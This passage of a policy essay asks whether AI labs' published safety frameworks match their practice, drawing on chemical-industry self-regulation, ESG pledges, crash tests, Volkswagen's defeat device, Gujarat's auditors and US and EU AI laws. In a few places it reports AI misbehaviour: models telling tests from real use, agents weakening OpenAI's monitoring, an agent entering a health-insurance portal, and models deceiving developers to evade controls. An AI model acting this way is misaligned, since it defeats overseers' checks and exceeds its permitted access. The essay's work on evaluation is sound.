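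The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. Matching members with similar non-members gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. A likely explanation is that members had good reasons of their own to follow the safety codes, since an explosion wrecks the company's equipment, injures its workers and gets into the news, whereas steady emissions mostly harm other people and attract little notice.

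The association announced in 2002 that outside auditors would have to certify every member. Certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete it. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

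These results don't show that outside checks are useless, because the auditors were checking management systems rather than pollution. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) explains that a company passes if it has a system for setting, reviewing and meeting environmental goals. The standard doesn't say how much the company may pollute. By 2002 government rules also covered about three quarters of what the programme had originally asked for, which left certification less to add. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, auditors who measured pollution had a real effect once the factories no longer chose and paid them.

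### Funds that signed a pledge

Investment funds that promise to be responsible hope to attract customers' money, which is easier to measure than the good name a chemical company hopes for. The Principles for Responsible Investment, launched in 2006 with support from the United Nations, commit signatories to consider environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues when they choose and oversee investments. A senior executive signs, and the firm pays a small annual fee and reports on its activities. By 2020 signatories managed more than $120 trillion.

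*Analyzing Active Fund Managers' Commitment to ESG* (Kim and Yoon, 2023) compares US funds before and after their managers signed the UN Principles for Responsible Investment. An earlier version, *Analyzing Active Managers' Commitment to ESG* (Kim and Yoon, 2021), covers 448 funds and reports that in the six quarters after signing, the flow of new money rose by 4.9 per cent of a fund's assets per quarter. That is enough to make a fund that would otherwise have stayed the same size about a third larger. No one has a comparable figure for β, the reward for displayed safety, at AI labs.

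The average ESG rating of the funds' holdings did not improve after signing, whichever of three data suppliers' company ratings Kim and Yoon used. The funds didn't switch to better-rated companies, and the companies they kept didn't improve. The funds had not been unusually responsible before signing either. Only funds that pick shares by computer made small gains. The organisation behind the principles did not remove any signatory for failing its minimum requirements until September 2020, after the years studied.

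A fund's managers may have signed as part of a wider sales campaign, in which case not all of the extra money came from signing. ESG ratings are also unreliable. Scores from two of the three suppliers had a correlation of only 0.07 for the same funds, so they were hardly measuring the same thing. Kim and Yoon accept that readers could reasonably see greenwashing in their results, but warn that they may have missed real work, such as private meetings with companies' managers.

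*Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?* (Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues, 2022) compared signatories with non-signatories among institutional investors worldwide. Outside the US, signatories held slightly better-rated shares, by about 13 per cent of a standard deviation, and the ratings of their holdings improved after they signed. In the US, signatories' shares were rated no better than those of other investors, yet only the American signatories attracted extra money by signing.

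The pledge was a more reliable sign of good conduct where signing it was worth less to the signatories. Frankel and Kartik's model of gaming would predict this, since higher stakes attract people who are good at looking responsible. But American fund managers were also less sure that the law let them consider ESG issues. After an official body in Britain settled the same question in 2013, British signatories improved relative to other British investors. Legal uncertainty may therefore explain some of the apparent effect of money.

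### The untested side of the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, crashes new cars and publishes ratings that buyers and manufacturers follow closely. In 2012 it introduced a test in which only the driver's-side quarter of a car's front hits a rigid barrier, at 40 miles per hour. The crash bypasses most of the structure that normally absorbs an impact. At first about 10 per cent of vehicles earned a "good" rating and 40 per cent a "poor" one. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of these vehicles earned a "good" rating after the changes.

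The institute next took seven small SUVs with good ratings and ran the same crash test on the passenger's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only one would have rated good again. Three were acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The RAV4's passenger compartment caved in up to 13 inches more than it had on the driver's side, and its door opened. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front*, Toyota had reinforced only the driver's side. The Subaru Forester looked the same on both sides under the bumper but still got a marginal rating for passengers, so a visual check couldn't reliably find the problem.

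Calling this cheating would be unfair, because every car on the road has a driver, many have no passenger, and IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly. Which sides manufacturers strengthened depended on who was testing. IIHS also ran an older crash test, with a wider overlap, on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, including the RAV4, and both did well. Countries that drive on the left run that test on the other side of the car, so a manufacturer selling worldwide had reason to strengthen both sides.

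In 2017 the institute began rating the passenger's side and made a decent result a condition of its top award. The first 13 midsize cars it rated all had good ratings for the driver, and ten also earned good ratings for the passenger (IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017)). These cars were newer than the SUVs and of a different type, so the comparison is rough. But several had better passenger airbags that seemed to be designed for the new test, and by 2023 nearly every vehicle tested was rated good on both sides.

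The ratings also correspond to fewer deaths. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that a driver's risk of dying in a frontal crash is 12 per cent lower in a good-rated vehicle than in a poor-rated one, after adjusting for vehicle type, vehicle weight and who was driving. The benefit is probably larger in the type of collision the test simulates, but crash records don't identify those collisions. Some of the difference may instead come from other improvements manufacturers made to the same cars. IIHS (2026) estimates that its crash tests together saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. That figure comes from the organisation that runs the tests, and it assumes that without them no more cars would have reached a good rating.

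### Volkswagen's two sets of emissions

Toyota's stronger driver's side did protect drivers, but Volkswagen's diesel cars met emission limits only during testing. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the US with software that detected the official laboratory test and turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

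The regulators had set a strict limit on the right pollutant, but they made the mistake of measuring it under conditions that a car's software could detect. A small nonprofit, the International Council on Clean Transportation, paid researchers at West Virginia University to put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drive them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens far exceeded the limit, while the third car, a BMW, mostly met it. The results came out in 2014, and Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical problems. It admitted to the software in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its new diesel models.

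The scandal has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion in fines, settlements and buy-backs, and some of those responsible went to prison. The scheme ran for six years. The people behind it presumably thought that nobody would test the cars on the road, and even a penalty that large doesn't deter people who don't expect to be caught.

### A is for hygiene

For years, economists' favourite example of a display that raised quality was Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grades. In January 1998, the county introduced A, B and C grades, based on inspections, for restaurants to post where customers could see them. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers' spending became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 per cent. They argued that diners moving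 to cleaner restaurants couldn't explain the whole fall, so kitchens must also have become cleaner. If so, both the selection term and the within-restaurant term of Price's equation were positive.

The health result did not hold up when Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined it in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), using more hospital records and a second set of data on reported illnesses. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the grades began, so hospital admissions were bound to fall afterwards. They fell just as much in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

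The higher scores alone are weak evidence that kitchens became cleaner. An inspector who knows that 89 points means a B in the window, and 90 an A, may overlook a cracked tile. If inspectors did this for 20 of every 100 restaurants, there would be 20 more As and no cleaner kitchens. In earlier work on San Diego, Ho found that nearly every restaurant had an A, so the grades gave diners almost no help in choosing between them. Restaurant grades may still do some good, since kitchens could have become cleaner without a measurable drop in hospital admissions. But crash tests are now the better-supported case of displayed and actual quality improving together.

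### Where AI labs stand

The table compares the five cases with AI labs on four features.

| | Who measures | Does the measure cover the real outcome? | How soon does failure show? | What does a false display cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before certification | The company | No, only management practices | Accidents at once, pollution in yearly reports | Almost nothing |
| Responsible-investment pledge | The investment firm | Barely, and the ratings disagree | Slowly, if at all | Almost nothing before 2020 |
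| Small-overlap crash test | An institute that insurers fund | One side of the car, then both | In the test itself, and on the road within years | A crash is hard to fake, and a bad rating is public |
| Volkswagen | Regulators and the company, in a laboratory | The right pollutant, but only during the test | After about six years | More than €30 billion |
| Restaurant grades | County inspectors | Only the kitchen on the day of the visit | Within days, but illness is hard to trace | A worse grade next time |
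| AI labs | Mostly the lab, with some invited outsiders | Some known dangers, under test conditions | Everyday faults quickly, catastrophic ones perhaps too late | Usually bad publicity |

Insurers paid for the crash tests, and their incentives were unusually good. They lose money when people are hurt, so they want a test that predicts injuries and have no reason to overrate a manufacturer's cars. They could have a similar interest in accurate tests of whether AI models leak clients' data or make expensive mistakes. Their interest in preventing a catastrophe is weaker, since an insurer can't lose more than it owns.

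To widen coverage, AI evaluators could copy what the institute did in 2016. It ran a close variant of the test that manufacturers had prepared for, published the difference in results, and later made the variant count towards the award. An evaluator could take a published test of whether a model helps with weapons and change the wording, the language or the tools the model can use. If the safeguards hold on the published questions but fail on the variants, the lab has prepared only for the published test, as some carmakers had reinforced only the driver's side. Volkswagen's case suggests also making the test hard to distinguish from ordinary use, because a model that can tell the two apart might behave better when tested, even if nobody at the lab intended it to.

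Certifying that a lab has a safety framework and a process for reviewing it would probably achieve less. Responsible Care's auditors checked for much the same thing at chemical companies, and their audits had no measurable effect on pollution or accidents.

The contrast between accidents and pollution under Responsible Care may be the closest guide to what labs will improve first. A model that deletes a customer's files embarrasses the lab within hours, as an explosion embarrasses a chemical company. Harm that is slow, rare or falls on strangers is more like pollution, and a lab could reduce the first kind of harm while neglecting the second. Outsiders can't count on outcome data to reveal that neglect. Los Angeles had hospital records for millions of people, yet researchers took sixteen years to show that an outbreak had produced the apparent benefit of restaurant hygiene grades.

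AI labs face little penalty for false displays of safety, as was true of Responsible Care's members. When xAI exceeded its own honesty limit, the main consequence was bad press. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect one another's plants, apparently with much better results. The institute twice passed its own findings to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had few companies and little price competition, so a company that admitted a fault seldom lost customers to a rival. The leading AI labs are few as well, but they compete fiercely, and a lab that reported a rival's faults would have trouble convincing anyone that its motive was safety.

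## Do laws and government pledges reward safety documents or safe practice?

Until recently, a lab that overstated its safety risked little more than bad publicity. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, added fines, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027. Investors and customers can only reward or ignore a safety display, but a government can also decide what it must contain and punish a false one.

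A law can require a lab to publish safety rules, to follow the rules it has published, or to reach a certain level of safety. The choice matters for the two labs described at the start, which publish nearly identical frameworks. The first gives its testers six weeks with the finished model, and the second gives them four days with an unfinished one. Both labs satisfy a duty to publish. The second probably also satisfies a duty to follow its framework, unless it specifies the length of the tests or the version tested.

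A duty to reach a level of safety would separate the two labs, but the regulator would need a way to measure safety, which is getting harder. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

### Five instruments

The table compares the three state laws with the EU's code for general-purpose AI and the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

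| | What a lab must show | Must it follow its own rules? | Must it reach a safety outcome? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A public framework, a public report with each new model, confidential incident reports | Yes | No | The Attorney General, without routine inspections |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, plus registration | Yes | No | A new state office and the Attorney General |
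| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same | Yes | No | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | A framework and a report on each model, sent to the regulator | Yes | Partly: the lab must judge the risks acceptable before release | The EU's AI Office, and often outside evaluators |
| White House Accord | An internal safety team, an outside auditor, a roadmap and a board review | Only as a moral commitment | In words: models should not hack into systems | An auditor that the lab hires and a committee of its own board |

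The Code, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it obeys the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has to show this some other way.

The Accord is the only one of the five that explicitly states an outcome, and it has no penalty. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the Accord calls on companies to ensure that their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. Three of the signatories had recently disclosed incidents of roughly that kind. President Trump called the agreement morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

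Legislators have tried to require a safe outcome by law. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have done the same, but the governor's changes removed the ban. There is a decent case for leaving out such a ban, because anyone can check whether a lab has published a document, whereas experts disagree about what makes a risk unreasonable. Labs would have had to guess, and a court might have settled the matter only after a disaster.

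The Accord's first deadlines also reward things that are easy to check. By 31 December 2026 each company has to form an internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. "Minimum internal standards" for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

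A lab could therefore meet every December deadline with a staff list, a signed contract and a press release, though auditors do have to be hired before they can report. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An investor who agreed with Sacks would have given the companies credit for safety teams they had not yet formed.

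### What California's law leaves open

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework if they have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models above a certain size. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, outside testing and the security of model weights. The law sets no minimum for any of them, so a company can cover outside testing by writing "we use outside testers where appropriate."

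A company can also change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could apparently loosen a rule and launch a model before explaining the change. Still, the duty to explain is an improvement on 2025, when xAI and Google DeepMind dropped specific commitments without clear reasons.

The law separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. Legislators added an exemption during the bill's passage for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The exemption might cover the second lab's chief executive, who sincerely says that the lab follows its framework. But the belief must also be reasonable, so an executive who never asked how long the testers had could still be violating the ban.

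This exemption covers only statements. A company that fails to follow its own framework has no such defence, though a court can set a lower penalty for a minor breach. SB 53 is therefore more lenient towards an honest mistake about the past than towards a promise that proved too ambitious.

Most of the incidents that have embarrassed labs would fall outside the reporting rules. A "critical safety incident" generally requires death or injury, or a catastrophe that hurts more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The theft of a model's weights counts only if someone is hurt as a result. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health insurance portal, and the government did not hear about it for three months. That delay would probably have been lawful under these rules. The case of the agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring is less clear, because the law also covers models that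 deceive their developer to get around its controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

Companies have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither state's public records law gives outsiders access to the reports (Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes New York's exemption). California will publish a yearly summary without names. Customers and investors can't reward a lab for a good record they can't see, but secrecy also keeps a lab that searches hard for incidents from looking worse than one that doesn't.

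### Who would notice a breach?

California has no inspectors who routinely compare a lab's testing with its framework. New York is in the early stages of building something closer to a regulator. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time hire at the state's AI oversight office in September 2026 (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The state's Attorney General set up a separate enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

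For now, a lab's own safety staff are the people most likely to notice a breach. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. If such an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The law protects disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with power to act, but that list doesn't include outside evaluators like METR. Tomek Korbak says that OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR. If so, the law's main protection may not have covered those conversations.

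Watchdog groups can notice breaches too, but only the Attorney General can sue over them. The Midas Project alleged that the release of GPT-5.3-Codex also broke SB 53. OpenAI defended the release by calling its framework's wording ambiguous. Before 2026, this dispute would have been about the company's reputation. Now a court could decide what the framework meant, though apparently none has yet considered the question.

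The dispute also shows that SB 53 makes frameworks legally enforceable, which they were not before. But OpenAI's defence would have been weaker if its framework had described the required safeguards more precisely.

### How the paperwork becomes the law

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but did not specify exactly what employers had to do to comply. In response, employers wrote anti-discrimination policies, opened equal opportunity offices and set up complaint procedures. Edelman called these *symbolic structures* because they showed attention to the law whether or not they changed who got hired and promoted.

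In *When Organizations Rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) read 1,024 federal employment discrimination decisions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges became more willing over time to treat the structures as evidence that an employer had behaved fairly, often without asking whether they worked. In 1998 the Supreme Court gave employers a defence against some harassment claims that depends partly on having a reasonable complaint procedure. Employers had thus helped to define compliance with the law.

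SB 53 similarly turned a voluntary industry practice into law in about two years. Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023, and other companies followed. According to the law's opening findings, leading developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as a best practice. The law makes frameworks compulsory and requires each company to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", which the same few companies will largely decide. If they all settle on four days of testing, a lab that allows four days can truthfully say that it follows the consensus.

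Supporters of the race to the top can cite the same history, since it ended with a state making frameworks binding on companies that would never have written one on their own. Legislators would have found it much harder to invent such a document themselves. Whether this was progress depends on what the frameworks make labs do, and the law specifies little of that.

Edelman thought some of these structures could have a real effect, since an equal opportunity officer may start to fight for the job's stated purpose. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, tested the effects of such structures with three decades of data on 708 American workplaces. Diversity training and evaluating managers on diversity did little to increase the share of women and Black Americans in management. Plans, committees and staff positions that made particular people responsible for the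 result worked considerably better.

By analogy, the Accord's internal teams and board committees may matter more than its roadmaps. A regulator could make this more likely by asking who at the lab can delay a launch, whether that person has ever done so, and who gets the blame if a test is skipped. SB 53 already requires companies to describe their internal governance, so California's Attorney General could compare those descriptions with what happens at the next release.

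### Eight minutes' revenue

State fines are tiny compared with the money at stake. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026)), and California can fine up to $1 million per violation. The table compares these amounts with Anthropic's revenue of about $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

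| Rule | Largest fine | Time Anthropic took to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, or a first violation of the RAISE Act | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| Later violations of the RAISE Act | $3 million | 24 minutes |
| SB 53 before its amendments | $10 million | 80 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3 per cent of yearly worldwide revenue, about $2 billion at this rate | 11 days |
| White House Accord | None | |

Suppose a lab would earn an extra $100 million by launching a week early, before finishing the tests in its framework. If it were sure to be fined $1 million, it would still gain $99 million. With a $2 billion fine, launching early would lose money on average if the chance of paying the fine were more than 5 per cent. The European Commission has been able to impose such fines on makers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal, which could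 cost a lab more than any fine.

The state fines apply per violation and could add up, but a court would have to find nearly 1,300 violations to cost Anthropic a week's revenue. The fines also weigh most heavily on the smallest companies the laws cover. A developer with $500 million in yearly revenue earns $1 million in about 18 hours. The limits on these fines do not rise with revenue, and the earlier penalty example showed that a fixed penalty deters less as the prize grows.

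A lawsuit can harm a lab in ways beyond the fine. The Attorney General could obtain internal messages, and people harmed by a model could use a proven breach as evidence of negligence. Corporate customers might also have to explain to their own lawyers why they kept buying from the lab. These consequences may deter a lab more than the fine does, though no case under SB 53 has yet concluded.

### Misled customers and misled shareholders

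US law already forbids companies from deceiving their customers, so the Federal Trade Commission can act against a false safety claim without an AI law. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The investigation began in the summer and reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that later that month the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

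Under the commission's usual test, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that affects what they buy. The company doesn't have to intend to mislead, so the test can cover the sincere second lab as well as a lab that lies. It may be harder to show that testing for catastrophic risks affects what customers buy, because there is so little evidence that they care about it. The commission normally presumes that a company's explicit claims matter to buyers, which would help, but a vague statement about caring deeply for safety would probably not be found deceptive.

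A first case of deception usually ends in an order to stop, without a fine, but breaking that order can be expensive. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating a 2012 privacy order. The commission could also use this power to help enforce the Accord. If a lab advertised its new auditor and then gave the auditor nothing to examine, the commission could argue that the advertisement was deceptive.

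Officials could use the same power to punish a company the government dislikes, and Anthropic warned of selective enforcement in its prospectus. If labs come to believe that political quarrels lead to investigations, they will put more effort into staying on good terms with officials, which would not improve their testing.

Shareholders have a stronger remedy than customers. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, a company is liable for a materially false or misleading statement in the prospectus of a share sale even if everyone involved believed it. Directors and the banks that manage the sale are liable too, unless they investigated properly, so they have a reason to check a lab's actual practices before the public buys its shares.

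These damages can be very large. Anthropic sold roughly 980 million shares at $83. If a false statement came to light and the price fell to $63, buyers could claim up to $20 per share, or almost $20 billion in total. Unlike a fixed fine, the damages grow with the value investors placed on the false claim, because that value determines how far the price falls when they learn the truth.

For the same reason, section 11 won't punish a false safety claim that investors never cared about. It also doesn't compensate for losses above the offer price. Anthropic's shares closed just above $97 on their first day, and a fall from there to $83 wouldn't give anyone a claim under it. The price might even rise if investors learned that a lab had skipped its tests and concluded that this would get it to market before its rivals.

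A mining case suggests that such claims can succeed after a disaster lowers the share price. Massey Energy had told investors that it was a leader in safety. In 2010 an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people, and the share price fell sharply. Investors sued for fraud, and a judge rejected the company's argument that its statements about safety were too vague to matter. The company that had bought Massey then paid shareholders $265 million to settle. For the worst AI accidents, a remedy that comes after the harm and depends on a fall in the share price may not be much use.

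### What sanctions do to a voluntary pledge

In theory, voluntary pledges look more promising than these examples suggest, provided that breaking one is punished. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two teams for a large prize. A careful team loses a small amount of payoff in every round and moves at speed 1. A careless team moves at speed *s*, greater than 1, but has a probability *r* of losing everything in a disaster. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more.

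When the prize is very large, two careful teams do better than two careless ones if

r > 1 − 1/s

but carelessness goes on spreading until

r > 1 − 1/(3s)

because a careful team that meets a careless one loses the race. If careless teams are 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 33 and 78 per cent. In between, everyone would be better off if everyone were careful, and left alone most teams are careless. Below 33 per cent, the model treats risk-taking as good for everyone, so a regulator that punished all of it would do harm.

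Han and colleagues then let teams pledge to be careful. A pledge takes effect only if both teams make it, and a team that breaks it is punished by losing speed. Teams that prefer to take risks can decline to pledge without being punished, and most do when the risk of disaster is low. When the risk is intermediate and punishing is inefficient, pledges backed by punishment make carelessness much rarer than punishment alone does. If punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some teams pledge and then cheat.

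In the lower part of that middle range, a team gains no head start by declining to pledge, because teams that keep their pledges stop being careful when they face a team that has made none. Anthropic's current policy is a little like this, in that it raises some safeguards if rivals do the same.

The size of the punishment matters a great deal. In one version of the model, an outside institution cuts a cheating team's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a careful team. Cutting it only to 1, the same speed as a careful team, works less well in the middle range. A fine that a lab earns back in eight minutes doesn't slow the lab down. To have the same effect as the model's institution, a regulator would have to delay the lab's next release, as the EU in principle can.

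The model is also unrealistic in that a catastrophe hurts only the team that took the risk. If bystanders suffer too, society would want caution over a wider range than the formula gives, and letting labs opt out is harder to defend.

### How much can buyers do with partial information?

Governments also hope that disclosure will help customers choose. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, with 330 people in an artificial market for lemons. Each participant made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake or a photograph showed skin cancer. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time, and bad ones, the lemons, 15 per cent.

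Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the lemons. A high score was therefore a more reliable sign of a good system in markets with fewer lemons. When three of the ten systems were lemons, seven of the eight high scorers were good, compared with one of four when nine were lemons.

Showing people the scores helped them pick better AI systems but did not change how often they used one. With three lemons in the market, they got about 1.2 more answers right out of ten, and with six lemons about 0.8 more. With nine lemons, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. A last group faced nine lemons but also saw each system's data quality, which identified the one good system with certainty. They got about three more answers right out of ten than people who saw no scores, although they still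 made 42 per cent of the decisions themselves.

A safety framework is at best this kind of partial information. It is a bad sign if a large lab doesn't have one, but having one is only weak evidence of safe practice, and the evidence gets weaker as more careless labs publish them. If frameworks become compulsory, every large lab will have one, so customers will no longer be able to identify a careless lab by its lack of a framework. They will need to compare what the frameworks contain or see other evidence, such as how much time the testers had.

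Conditions in the experiment were more favorable to disclosure than those in the AI industry are likely to be. Every score was true, no seller tried to raise its score, and participants learned at once whether each answer was right. Customers get no such feedback on a lab's weapons tests. Participants also bore all the consequences of a bad choice, while buyers of AI do not.

### Would penalties make labs promise less?

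SB 53 fines a company for failing to follow its own safety framework but lets the company decide how much the framework demands. A serious objection to the law is that a lab can avoid fines by promising less. A lab that promises six weeks of testing and does five has broken the law, while a lab that promises "appropriate" testing and spends four days on it may not have. Lawyers will notice that a careful lab takes a larger legal risk by setting itself a demanding standard.

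Recent events support the objection only modestly. Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with non-binding goals less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but it gave other reasons, and a $1 million fine is unlikely to have been the deciding factor. xAI dropped its numerical limits in August 2025, before the governor had signed the law, which shows that labs can weaken their promises without legal pressure. Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence, because the liability for statements in a prospectus is large, and Anthropic filled about 94 pages with risks.

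The effect should depend on the size of the penalty. Suppose a firm promise earns a lab trust worth 10, a careful lab breaks it by bad luck 20 per cent of the time, a careless lab breaks it 80 per cent of the time, and a court fines every breach. Both labs make the promise if the fine is below 12.5, and neither does if it is above 50. In between, only the careful lab promises, which is what outsiders want. The objection holds for very heavy penalties, but fines of a few minutes' revenue are surely so light that both labs would promise.

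One reply is that silence should count against a lab. If the most careful lab proves how safe it is, the next most careful has a reason to do the same, because buyers will otherwise assume it is worse than it is. This continues until only the worst lab says nothing. Erlei and colleagues note that this often fails in practice because sellers disclose what makes them look good and withhold the rest. AI investors have also shown little sign of punishing silence. Nine months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, it raised more than $81 billion.

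Having fewer promises may also do less harm than it seems. If a lab withdraws a promise it would have broken, its displayed safety moves closer to its practice and outsiders are better informed. The withdrawal does harm when the promise was influencing what the lab did.

Legislators can also set a minimum for what a lab must promise. SB 53 lists required topics, and the EU Code goes further by specifying in some detail what a risk assessment must include. A minimum standard protects careful labs because a rival can't gain an advantage over them by promising nothing. But it can go out of date quickly, and the companies it binds will help to write it.

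The most promising approach is to treat facts and promises differently. US securities law already does this for established public companies. It gives them some protection for forecasts that turn out wrong, except in an initial public offering, but none for lying about last year's results. For AI labs, the heavy penalty would apply to false statements about past events, such as "outside testers had the finished model for 42 days". A careful lab could always avoid that penalty by giving the true number. Broken promises about the future would bring a lighter penalty and a duty to explain.

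California's SB 53 is in part stricter about broken commitments than about false statements, because it exempts statements made in good faith but has no such exemption for companies that break their own safety frameworks. But it also requires companies to publish a report with every new model, including a summary of the risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. If California also required the dates on which testers received the finished model, a lab could not avoid disclosing them by promising less in its framework.

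## Can outside evaluators keep the display tied to the practice?

Outside evaluators can report what a lab would rather leave out, but they need the lab's permission for access, and some also need its money. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to judge the lab leniently. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment with factories in western India.

### The auditors of Gujarat

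Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose its auditor, paid the fee and could hire someone else the next year. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan had independent engineers measure the same chimneys again. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), they report that auditors put 7 per cent of plants over the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

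A passing report was therefore almost worthless as evidence of compliance. The auditors passed 93 per cent of plants, but only 41 per cent complied, so learning that a plant had passed could raise the estimated chance that it complied from 41 per cent to at most about 44 per cent.

The economists then worked with the state regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 plants over two years. A lottery matched auditors to plants, and the auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. Auditors knew that engineers would repeat some of their readings, but not which ones. In the second year, accurate auditors also earned more.

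Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was actually over. Plants under the new rules also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than plants under the old ones, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so they were evidently able to measure chimney emissions accurately under the old rules too.

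Because the experiment changed several things together, it can't show how much each one contributed. The fixed fee was higher than many plants had been paying, and auditors are more likely to take the measurements when the fee covers the work. The regulator could also close a plant, so an honest reading had consequences. AI labs are harder to check in that two experts may disagree about what a model's test results mean, whereas a second engineer can measure the same chimney a few weeks later and get a comparable number. The nearest equivalent is for a second evaluator to rerun the tests or regrade the same transcripts.

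In the second invented industry described earlier, display and practice had a covariance of 0.2, below the break-even value of one third, so average practice fell. If an evaluator exposes two of the four labs that looked safe but weren't, the covariance rises to 0.4 and average practice starts to improve. If the evaluator also vindicates two of the four careful labs that had looked careless, the covariance reaches 0.6. If it instead passes all twenty labs, as Gujarat's auditors nearly did with their plants, the covariance falls to zero.

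### How much can an audit rule out?

An AI lab can be called "audited" whether the auditor spent a week with a chatbot or a year inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What an outsider can conclude | What the auditor needs | Can anyone do it yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
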